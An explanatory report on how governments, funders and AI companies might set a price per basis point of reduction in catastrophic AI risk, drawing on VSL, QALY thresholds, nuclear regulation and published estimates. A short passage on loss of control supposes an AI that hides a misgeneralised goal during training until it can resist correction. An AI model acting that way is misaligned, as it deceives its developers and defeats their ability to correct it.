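# Willingness-to-pay thresholds for reducing catastrophic AI risk

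## What a price for catastrophic AI risk would be

A willingness-to-pay threshold is a stated maximum price for a unit of benefit. Whoever sets one commits in advance to buy the benefit at or below that price and to reject anything more expensive. Health services set such thresholds for a year of healthy life. In the past few years, economists, philosophers and charitable funders have asked whether governments and AI companies should set one for reducing the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and how high it should be. A convenient unit for this is a one basis point reduction in probability, which is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 chance in 10,000.

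Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion, and a finance ministry's analysts think it would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years by one basis point, from 1.5% to 1.49%. The ministry would buy the measure if it had published a price of $20 billion per basis point, and refuse if its price were $5 billion. In both cases, the only remaining dispute is whether the measure would cut the risk by one basis point, which is a question of fact.

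A ministry that states no price for reducing catastrophic AI risk still implies one when it decides whether to fund a measure. If a measure costs $10 billion and reduces the risk by one basis point, buying it shows that the ministry will pay at least $10 billion per basis point, and refusing shows that it will not pay that much. Suppose the ministry buys it, but a second office in the same government turns down a $2 billion measure with the same effect because nobody has compared the two decisions. The government has then paid $10 billion for a basis point that it could have had for $2 billion.

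A country's response to a risk can imply a price that nobody chose. Jones (2025) estimates in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans therefore paid about 0.13% of GDP per basis point if that sacrifice removed the entire risk, or three times as much if it removed a third.

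AI companies also necessarily accept some risk when they release a powerful model, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their example is a one-basis-point (0.01%) increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

### The terms of the calculation

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses one in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* when he remarks that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of the world's population, so 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. If it meant 0.1% of a 5% risk, the cut would be half a basis point and would save a twentieth as many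 people. Stating the cut in basis points avoids this ambiguity. Reducing the probability of human extinction by one basis point would save more than 800,000 expected lives.

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or organisation would give up to get something. Economists measure it for reducing small risks of death by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one basis point (1 in 10,000), together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), and US agencies use figures of roughly this size. The VSL applies to small risks spread over many people, not to rescuing a particular person.

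Health economists more often count years than lives. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health, such as two years at half of full health. The best-known published thresholds, including the one Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence applies to new treatments, are prices per QALY.

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a measure's costs and benefits in money and favours the measure if the benefits are larger. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Counting only American lives, and using a low value of a statistical life ($7 million),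 they value that reduction at $1.27 trillion if it came at once. They then assume, cautiously, that all the costs fall today and all the benefits arrive in ten years, so they apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. At 7% a year the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion, and at 3% it would be about $945 billion, so the benefits exceed the costs at either rate.

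Their figures put the programme at $40 billion per basis point, but that is an average, and a threshold should be compared with marginal cost, the cost of the next unit. Using marginal rather than average cost can reverse a decision. Say the ministry's $10 billion measure consists of $1 billion of testing that removes 0.6 of a basis point and $9 billion of other work that removes the remaining 0.4. The testing costs about $1.7 billion per basis point and the other work $22.5 billion. A ministry with a price of $5 billion per basis point should refuse the package and buy only the testing.

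A value-based threshold is set at what the benefit is worth to the people who receive it, while an opportunity-cost threshold is set at what the same money would achieve in its best alternative use. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, illustrates the difference with headphones. Good ones are worth at least $6,000 to him in concentration and peace of mind, and he would pay that if he had to, but paying it would be silly when excellent ones cost less than $500. He suspects that funders have confused these two amounts for years and have overvalued projects as a result.

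### Which catastrophes, and how likely

A price per basis point of risk means very little unless the event is defined. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. The categories overlap, but a nuclear war could kill 5 billion people without being an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. The price also depends heavily on the size of the event, because one basis point of risk amounts to 500,000 expected deaths for an event that kills 5 billion people and 100 for an event that kills a million.

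Writers mostly have two routes to AI catastrophe in mind. One is misuse, in which AI enables people to do the harm. Jones's example, in an interview with Gilson (2026), is an AI-engineered supervirus in the wrong hands, and the economist Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, worries about far more powerful systems that could bring down a power grid. The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Shulman and Thornley describe a small, harmless precursor. Researchers trained a program to win a video game by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program kept heading right. A far more capable system that had picked up the wrong goal would have reason to behave well during training and hide that goal until it could resist correction.

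Jones adopts 1% over roughly a decade as a conservative baseline for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates more than 10% by 2070.

### Four figures that are not the price

People who discuss spending on AI safety often quote large numbers that look like thresholds but aren't. Suppose the ministry from the earlier example values avoiding the catastrophe altogether at $200 trillion and has $60 billion to spend on AI safety over the decade. Its rules cap the estimated risk at 1%, and the risk now stands at 1.5%. It has set its price at $5 billion per basis point because it knows of other measures available at about that rate.

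| Figure | In the example | What follows for the $10 billion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Price (the threshold) | $5 billion per basis point | Refuse it: it costs twice the price |
| Risk limit | 1% over ten years | It falls far short: the risk drops only to 1.49% |
| Total budget | $60 billion | The ministry can afford it |
| Total value | $200 trillion | It is worth having: one basis point of $200 trillion is $20 billion |
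| Break-even figure | 2 basis points | It would have to work twice as well as the analysts expect |

The ministry could cite any one of these rows and sound reasonable, but they support different decisions and can conflict. Reducing the risk to the 1% limit takes a cut of fifty basis points, which at $5 billion each comes to $250 billion, over four times the budget. To keep to its limit, the ministry would have to find the money or stop the activity that creates the risk.

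A risk limit is a ceiling on the probability of harm that applies whatever the cost. Koessler and colleagues collect examples from other industries. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one basis point) is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Applying that test requires some idea, stated or not, of what a reduction in risk is worth, so even a system built on limits needs something like a price.

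AI companies have been vague about limits too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and every one got less than 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They argue that a company that doesn't define its tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders then have trouble scrutinising that tolerance.

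A total budget for reducing AI risk depends on how much risk there is and how well spending reduces it. Jones estimates such a budget and concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion. In about a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, though, the best budget is zero because the risk is negligible or the spending does nothing, even though the lowest value he gives for a life is about $5 million.

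Total value is the sum at stake if the catastrophe happens, and it produces the enormous numbers. Wolfers thinks the stakes of advanced AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. The ministry's $200 trillion is a real estimate, which NunoSempere attributes to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Dividing it by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point, but NunoSempere doubts that this is the right price for choosing among ways to reduce existential risk. He thinks the figure was meant to show that such work could beat global health spending. A funder could accept that comparison and still expect to buy a basis point for much less.

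Break-even analysis calculates how large a risk reduction must be to justify a given cost. It is useful when nobody trusts the estimate of the reduction, but it needs a price per unit of reduction as an input. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion for ten basis points implies $64.6 billion for one, so their $400 billion programme breaks even at about 6.2 basis points. At that price, a sceptic who thinks the programme would achieve only three should reject it.

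### Who could set one, and whether anyone has

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly publish a price, and each would be giving up something different. A finance ministry spends taxes that could go to hospitals or roads. A regulator mostly spends the money of the companies it regulates, often by delaying them. An AI laboratory spends its own revenue and gives up some of its lead over competitors, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are neither its shareholders nor its customers. A philanthropic funder has a fixed budget and wants to get the most from it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk limits, and the argument seems to apply to prices too, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

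As of early December 2026, no government or AI laboratory appears to have published a price per unit of catastrophic AI risk. The prices NunoSempere listed in July 2026 come from individuals and philanthropic bodies and range from a few million dollars to tens of billions per basis point. It is not clear that governments have estimated even the cost of the disaster itself. In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) urged the US government to have the most severe AI risks priced, as it has long required insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would produce a total value, which could be a starting point for setting a threshold.

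AI laboratories have accepted that benefits should be weighed against risks, but have not said how much risk a given benefit would justify. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists "determining acceptable risk-benefit tradeoffs" among the work that the industry body's members still have under way, and adds that it requires public discussion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026 version) describes the policy as how the company aims to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February 2026 version, Anthropic also reports its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. If those reasons rest partly on how little its own models add to existing risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

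## Prices already used for health and safety

For decades, governments have put prices on risks more ordinary than an AI catastrophe. American agencies price road deaths, the English health service prices a year of healthy life, and nuclear regulators price a dose of radiation. Most of the evidence behind these prices has no equivalent for AI. The way companies, ministers and regulators behaved once the prices were public is a better guide for AI.

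### Estimating the value of a statistical life

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that are otherwise alike, and economists treat the difference as the price of the extra risk. For example, if employers have to pay workers $900 on average to take on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the VSL is $9 million (Sunstein 2013, *The value of a statistical life*).

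It is hard to isolate the part of a wage difference that compensates for risk. Suppose two warehouse crews do similar work. In one, 1 worker in 10,000 dies on the job each year and the pay is $45,000. In the other, 2 in 10,000 die and the pay is $46,400. The second crew also works nights, and night shifts in equally safe warehouses pay $500 more than day shifts. Subtracting that $500 from the $1,400 pay gap leaves $900 for the extra risk, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million. If the night premium were $1,000, only $400 would be left and the VSL would be $4 million.

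Economists make this adjustment statistically, across thousands of workers, for education, experience and other factors they can measure. Sunstein lists nine early wage studies, of the kind American agencies have long relied on, with estimates ranging from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. The method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones.

Surveys are the other source of VSL estimates. Researchers describe a small risk, such as a 1-in-100,000 chance of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, and ask what people would pay to avoid it. An average answer of $90 would imply a VSL of $9 million. A survey can isolate the risk of death from everything else about a job, but the question is hypothetical and most people have never considered anything like it. The answers also depend on whether the question is about removing a risk or accepting one.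 In Sunstein's example, people would pay $25 to remove an existing 1-in-100,000 risk but want $100 to accept a new one, so the VSL is either $2.5 million or $10 million. Wage data avoid this problem because the premium one worker gains by taking the dangerous job is the same premium another gives up by refusing it.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or $1,420 for a cut of one basis point in one person's risk of death. The department started with $2.5 million in 1993, according to its memorandum *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Since 2013 it has adjusted a 2012 value of $9.1 million each year for inflation and growth in real incomes. The increase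 of more than half since then therefore comes from these adjustments, not from new research on what people will pay for safety.

Agencies apply the same VSL to rich and poor people. Sunstein (2023) explains in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that whether this helps poor people depends on who pays. Suppose poor car buyers would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, and the government, using an average VSL of $10 million, requires a safety feature that costs $100. If the buyers bear the cost, the rule makes them buy safety they would rather do without, but if the government or richer people bear it, poor buyers gain.

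### Prices for a year of healthy life

American researchers have long treated $50,000 per QALY as the line between good and poor value. The figure has a weak basis. The usual explanation is that it came from the cost of a year of kidney dialysis, which Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has covered for patients of nearly all ages since the 1970s. But Congress agreed to cover dialysis without working out what a year of life was worth, and researchers kept citing $50,000 through three decades in which prices doubled. Many now use $100,000 or $150,000 instead. A 2010 law forbids Medicare to use a cost-per-QALY threshold in deciding what to cover.

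In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a cost-effectiveness threshold in deciding which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. For most of NICE's existence, this threshold was a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes how the range worked. NICE would normally recommend a medicine that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. For medicines within the range, its committees also weighed factors such as the uncertainty of the evidence and how innovative the drug was. Above £30,000, they did not consider a medicine cost-effective unless an exception applied.

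On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026, and NICE has since confirmed that the new figures are in place. A drug that costs £66,000 more than existing treatment and gives a patient two more QALYs costs £33,000 per QALY, so it would have failed the old test but could pass the new one. The stated purpose, in the announcement by NICE (2025), was to improve "the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies in the UK". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported that the increase was also part of a trade agreement under which British medicines enter the US free of tariffs for three years. Neither reason concerns what a QALY is worth to patients. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since NICE opened in 1999, so the new upper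 figure buys less than the old lower figure did then.

When the NHS pays for a new drug out of a fixed budget, it gives up health elsewhere. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated how much by studying how death rates vary with local health spending, after allowing for differences in need and for sicker places receiving more money. Their published estimates range from about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY, and the health department uses £15,000 in its own assessments. At £13,000, a drug that costs £33,000 per QALY takes away about 2.5 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

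In July 2026, Cross, Claxton and Hill applied estimates of this kind to the trade agreement in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*. They put its cost to the English NHS at £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and predicted about 229,000 additional deaths, because the money would have to come from other care. They also cite a finding that the drugs NICE approved under the old threshold between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million healthy years, while the same money spent elsewhere in the NHS would have produced five million.

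A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that these are modelled deaths that can never be counted, and that the calculation gives no value to the medicines the extra money buys. It applies the same method to recent pay rises for junior hospital doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which it presents as absurd. The objection about missing benefits is a good one and weakens the 229,000 figure, but it weakens the underlying estimate of what NHS spending achieves less. The reply offers no alternative to that estimate, and even the health department's figure of £15,000 is well below the bottom of NICE's range.

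### Radiation doses and the British safety test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a price on radiation exposure. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. The NRC multiplied a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.0 million by the estimated risk of fatal cancer from one person-rem, 0.00058, and rounded the result. Shielding that spares 200 workers half a rem each would avoid 100 person-rem, so it is worth up to $520,000. Because both inputs are uncertain, staff repeat their calculations with $2,600 and $7,800 per person-rem.

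This price assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose, so a tiny dose to many people counts the same as a large dose to a few. But the NRC tells staff when to use a higher figure for rare accidents that would expose part of the population to high doses. The 2011 Fukushima accident also led the commission to review how it counts property damage and economic disruption around a plant, which a price per person-rem leaves out.

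The NRC has been slow to update its figure, which stayed at $2,000 from 1995 to 2022. Putting the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million into the formula would give about $8,200, more than the NRC's upper test value.

The outdated figure of $5,200 per person-rem, which Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff have used as one input to their analyses, could soon decide whether a nuclear worker gets more protection. American rules have required nuclear operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. Following a presidential order, the NRC proposed a rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, that would delete this duty on the ground that it allows too much subjectivity. According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, operators whose workers receive less than the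 limit of 5 rem a year could instead show that further protection would cost too much, and the NRC offers the $5,200 figure as an example of a reasonable cut-off. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees no technical basis for the change.

British law favours safety when weighing cost against risk. Nuclear operators must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed in an underground collapse. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to employers generally, and an employer who claims to have done enough has to prove it.

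To apply the test, analysts value the deaths that a precaution would prevent, at a little over £2 million each in British government practice, and multiply by a "disproportion factor". The safety regulator has never fixed a single factor. For the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Suppose a modification to a reactor would prevent 0.05 expected deaths over the plant's life, a benefit of about £100,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at a cost of £300,000, but with a factor of 10 the operator would have to install it at any cost up to about £1 million. The amount an operator must be prepared to spend per death prevented therefore rises from £2 million towards £20 million as the risk approaches the level that regulators will not tolerate.

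### What happened once the prices were public

Explicit prices have made decisions more consistent, but only where they apply. NICE evaluates about 70 medicines a year against the same range, and the Department of Transportation uses one VSL for all its rules and investments. However, medicines account for less than 12% of NHS spending, and the NHS rarely assesses staffing or how it organises services this way. Most ways of helping people to stop smoking save the NHS money, and according to Cross and colleagues even the most expensive costs less than £7,000 per QALY. About six million British adults could still benefit from them. If a health service pays more than £30,000 per QALY for a new drug while those adults could still be helped to quit, it is not spending consistently across health care.

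Sellers have reason to charge whatever the threshold allows. When the ceiling rises by £5,000, a company with a patented drug that adds one QALY can raise its price by £5,000 without making patients any healthier. Cross and colleagues expect the new range mostly to raise prices in this way, because NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated and expects the change to add only three to five a year. Their critics reply that the approval rate makes the old system look better than it was, since it leaves out drugs that companies never launched in Britain. According to industry figures, 59% of the medicines launched worldwide between 2012 and 2021 were available in the UK, against 85% in the United States. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the drug manufacturers' trade body has already claimed better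 access. The change could both raise prices for existing drugs and lead to more launches, but the early evidence for more launches comes from the companies that receive the higher prices.

Exceptions to NICE's ordinary range have become more common. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times the ordinary range. Since 2022 it has also multiplied the QALYs of the most severely ill patients by as much as 1.7, which raises a £35,000 ceiling to nearly £60,000. In 2011 the government created a separate fund that paid for some cancer drugs NICE had turned down. These exceptions reflect a real public sentiment that a dying patient or a child with a rare disease has a stronger claim. But the money comes from the same health service, so other patients lose out, and they are hard to identify.

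Until 2026 NICE applied its threshold independently. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), the government gave ministers the power to set the threshold and dropped the requirement that NICE consult the public on the resulting changes. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the proposal, 76% opposed dropping the consultation, and many feared political interference. The department replied that an elected government should decide how much of the health budget goes to new medicines. This is a fair reason for ministers to choose the price, but a poor one for choosing it without published evidence, and the government has not released its assessment of what the UK–US pharmaceuticals agreement will cost. *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal* (Bone, 2026) reports that the chairs of six parliamentary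 committees asked the National Audit Office in September 2026 to examine whether the agreement is good value.

A government can also stop using a price. In its January 2026 economic analysis of a rule on emissions from new gas turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) confirms that it is "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particles that lodge deep in the lungs. The agency will keep estimating the tons of pollution a rule prevents, but it will not convert them into dollars until it trusts its models. It argues that its past figures gave the public a false sense of precision, partly because they often relied on a national average value per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on where it goes and how many people live there.

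The decision covers only two pollutants, but by the agency's own account they supplied most of the monetized benefits of many air rules. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said that leaving out the dollar figure did not mean ignoring people's health. The analysis that omits this figure still estimates that the turbine rule will save industry $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for the 2024 proposal, which it later changed. Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to publish a range, as the NRC does with its $2,600 and $7,800. Without the figure, officials will weigh dollars against tons of gas at an implied price that nobody outside can check.

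### What carries over to catastrophic AI risk

The NRC's method carries over most directly. A ministry could take a value for one death, multiply it by the expected deaths per basis point of catastrophic risk, repeat the calculation with higher and lower values, and publish the formula so that others can update it. It could also borrow two features of the British test, a price that rises as risk approaches a limit and the rule that the operator must prove it has done enough. NICE's experience suggests settling in advance who may change the price and what evidence they must publish. It also points to a risk in buying safety work from a few specialised suppliers, who would learn from a published price how much to charge.

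The evidence is much harder to carry over to AI risk. Economists can infer a VSL from wages because jobs differ in danger and workers can choose between them. Everyone faces the risk of an AI catastrophe whatever their job, so no wage reflects it. Statisticians know the death rate in each occupation from long records, and Claxton's group could compare many local areas that spent different amounts. No AI catastrophe has happened, and there is only one world to observe, so researchers have neither past cases to count nor separate areas to compare.

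Sunstein thinks the case for using people's own willingness to pay is strongest when those who benefit from a protection also pay for it. An AI laboratory that delays a model, however, bears much of the cost itself, while nearly all the people it protects live elsewhere. Releasing a dangerous model also adds a new risk, and people want more money to accept a risk than they will pay to remove one. Wage data avoid this problem, but a price based on what people would pay to remove the risk may be too low for judging the release.

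One basis point of extinction risk adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance of dying, about the size of risk that wage studies measure. But a warehouse worker who accepts $900 for that risk expects family, friends and everyone else to survive if the worker dies, so the $900 includes no compensation for their deaths.

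## A price based on the lives of people now alive

The most direct way to price a one-basis-point reduction in catastrophic risk is to multiply the expected deaths it would avert by the value of a statistical life, as the NRC does for radiation. This method doesn't require a view on how much future generations matter. Published estimates using it range from about $11 billion to $340 billion per basis point for the United States.

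### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley value a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk at $646 billion. Their calculation starts from the 5 billion deaths in their definition of a global catastrophe. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe in the next ten years would kill at least 5 in every 9 people. They assume that Americans would be as likely to die as anyone else, so the cut in risk lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that avoids 181,500 expected deaths.

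Valuing those deaths at $7 million each and discounting over ten years at 7% gives the $646 billion. Reducing the risk by one basis point is worth a tenth of this, or about $65 billion for 18,150 American lives.

Their second version counts years of life instead of deaths. Americans alive in the early 2030s will have about 14.6 billion years of life left in total, and a catastrophe would destroy five-ninths of those years. Shulman and Thornley value each year at $100,000, which is roughly the old $50,000 threshold updated for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s. With the same discounting, reducing the risk by ten basis points is worth $412 billion, or about $41 billion per basis point. This is lower than the figure based on deaths because a $7 million VSL works out to about $157,000 per remaining year of life.

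The $412 billion barely exceeds the programme's $400 billion cost. At the original $50,000 per year it would be $206 billion, and the programme as a whole would not be worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures still would be at that price. They may well be right, but they give no separate figures for those measures.

Both versions include some Americans who would die in 2035 but have not been born yet. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Counting only that share reduces the $646 billion to $517 billion, or about $52 billion per basis point, and the programme still passes.

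These inputs are deliberately cautious. With the Department of Transportation's central VSL for 2021 ($11.8 million), a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of fifty basis points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate than ten, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. Most of the increase in benefits comes from assuming that the programme reduces risk five times as much. The price per basis point rises by a factor of only 2.5, from $65 billion to $161 billion.

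### Whether every part of the programme would pass

On the cautious figures, the programme costs $40 billion per basis point, compared with a price of $65 billion. One objection is that when the average cost is this close to the price, some parts of the programme probably cost more than the price. If half the money bought eight of the ten basis points, the other half would buy the remaining two at $100 billion each, and cost-benefit analysis would support only the first half.

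Thornley answers that the margin is much wider than it looks. The programme's listed costs add up to $319.6 billion, which he and Shulman rounded up to $400 billion. They counted that whole cost at the start and the benefits only at the end, and they ignored smaller catastrophes. He thinks each measure would plausibly pass with more reasonable assumptions.

Part of that wider margin depends on the fifty-basis-point estimate, the kind of guess the objection is about. But the answer mostly holds without it. If the programme removes only ten basis points, the central VSL and a 3% rate still give benefits of about $1.6 trillion, five times the $320 billion cost. A measure just over a fifth as effective as the average would then still be worth buying. Some may be less effective than that, and nobody has estimated the measures' individual effects.

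The AI spending would be easy to justify on its own. About $300 billion of the $320 billion would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. At $65 billion per basis point, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.15 of a basis point, or 1 in 65,000.

Whether the programme would do even that is a matter of judgement. Shulman and Thornley can use history to defend the pandemic measures. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. There is no such record for AI disasters. For the programme as a whole, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we now know,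 and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This claim seems modest but is hard to check.

The price is also much lower for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a death avoided at a little over £2 million. By Shulman and Thornley's method, a basis point of risk reduction would be worth about £7.6 billion to Britain before discounting and less than £4 billion after, under a tenth of the American figure. Neither Britain nor any other country of its size could justify the whole programme alone.

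Thornley responds that countries could share the cost. He and Shulman give the example of a $1 trillion measure that reduces the risk by ten basis points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill. Reducing the risk by one basis point avoids at least 500,000 expected deaths worldwide, fewer than 4% of them American. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore set a price far below what the reduction is worth to everyone.

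### The same method with tournament forecasts

In 2022, more than 200 specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, spent four months forecasting catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the results, with a $7 million VSL and a 3% discount rate. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. Removing a hundredth of that risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, and removing a hundredth of the risk from all causes would be worth $44 billion. The post's author had not checked the workings, but the two figures are consistent. A hundredth of 0.73% is 0.73 of a basis point, so the AI figure implies a price of about $11.5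 billion per basis point, as does the all-cause figure. The price for extinction is about $115 billion per basis point, ten times as much, because the calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills only a tenth of the population.

Removing one basis point of risk is worth the same whichever forecast is used. But the tournament's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, so a measure that removes a hundredth of the risk is worth about $57 billion on the specialists' forecast and $8.4 billion on the superforecasters'.

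### Jones's price

Jones starts with a simpler calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion. Since 1% is 100 basis points, the price is $340 billion per basis point of risk avoided.

Jones's figure is a little over five times Shulman and Thornley's $65 billion. He prices an event that kills everyone, while they price one that kills five people in nine, which accounts for a factor of 1.8. He doesn't discount, which accounts for a factor of almost 2, and his VSL is 1.4 times theirs. A slightly larger population explains the rest.

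| Calculation | Who dies | Value of life | Discounting | US price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasts, catastrophe | 10% of people | $7 million per death | 3% for 28 years | $11.5 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, life-years | 5 in 9 | $100,000 per year | 7% for 10 years | $41 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 5 in 9 | $7 million per death | 7% for 10 years | $65 billion |
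| Tournament forecasts, extinction | Everyone | $7 million per death | 3% for 28 years | $115 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, central values | 5 in 9 | $11.8 million per death | 3% for 10 years | $161 billion |
| Jones, simple version | Everyone | $10 million per death | None | $340 billion |

The highest price is thirty times the lowest because of different assumptions about the size of the event, the value of a life and the treatment of time. None of the difference comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. A government could narrow the range a great deal by settling those three assumptions before asking anyone for a forecast of the risk.

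Jones notes that $100,000 is a one-time sum to weigh against the rest of a person's life. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the risk arrives, it comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year. That would be the most worth paying to remove the whole 1% risk for certain, which no available spending can do. Jones built a model to work out how much to spend, given how much risk the money removes.

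### Jones's spending model

The model has one representative person, who stands for everyone. This person has an income *y* over a period of *T* years and divides it between ordinary consumption, *c*, and spending on reducing AI risk, *x*. At the end of the period, extinction either happens or doesn't. Its probability is δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

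*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

The first term is the utility, or satisfaction, the person gets from consuming now. *V* is the utility of the rest of their life if they survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person is selfish and puts no value on future generations, although Jones also tries a version with one future generation.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar must be worth the same whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety. Economists call this the first-order condition:

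*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts the condition in dollars. If a life is worth about $10 million, people should keep spending until the last dollar from each person lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million.

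Jones then has to say how well the spending works. He assumes that some of the risk is out of reach and that the rest shrinks with diminishing returns:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

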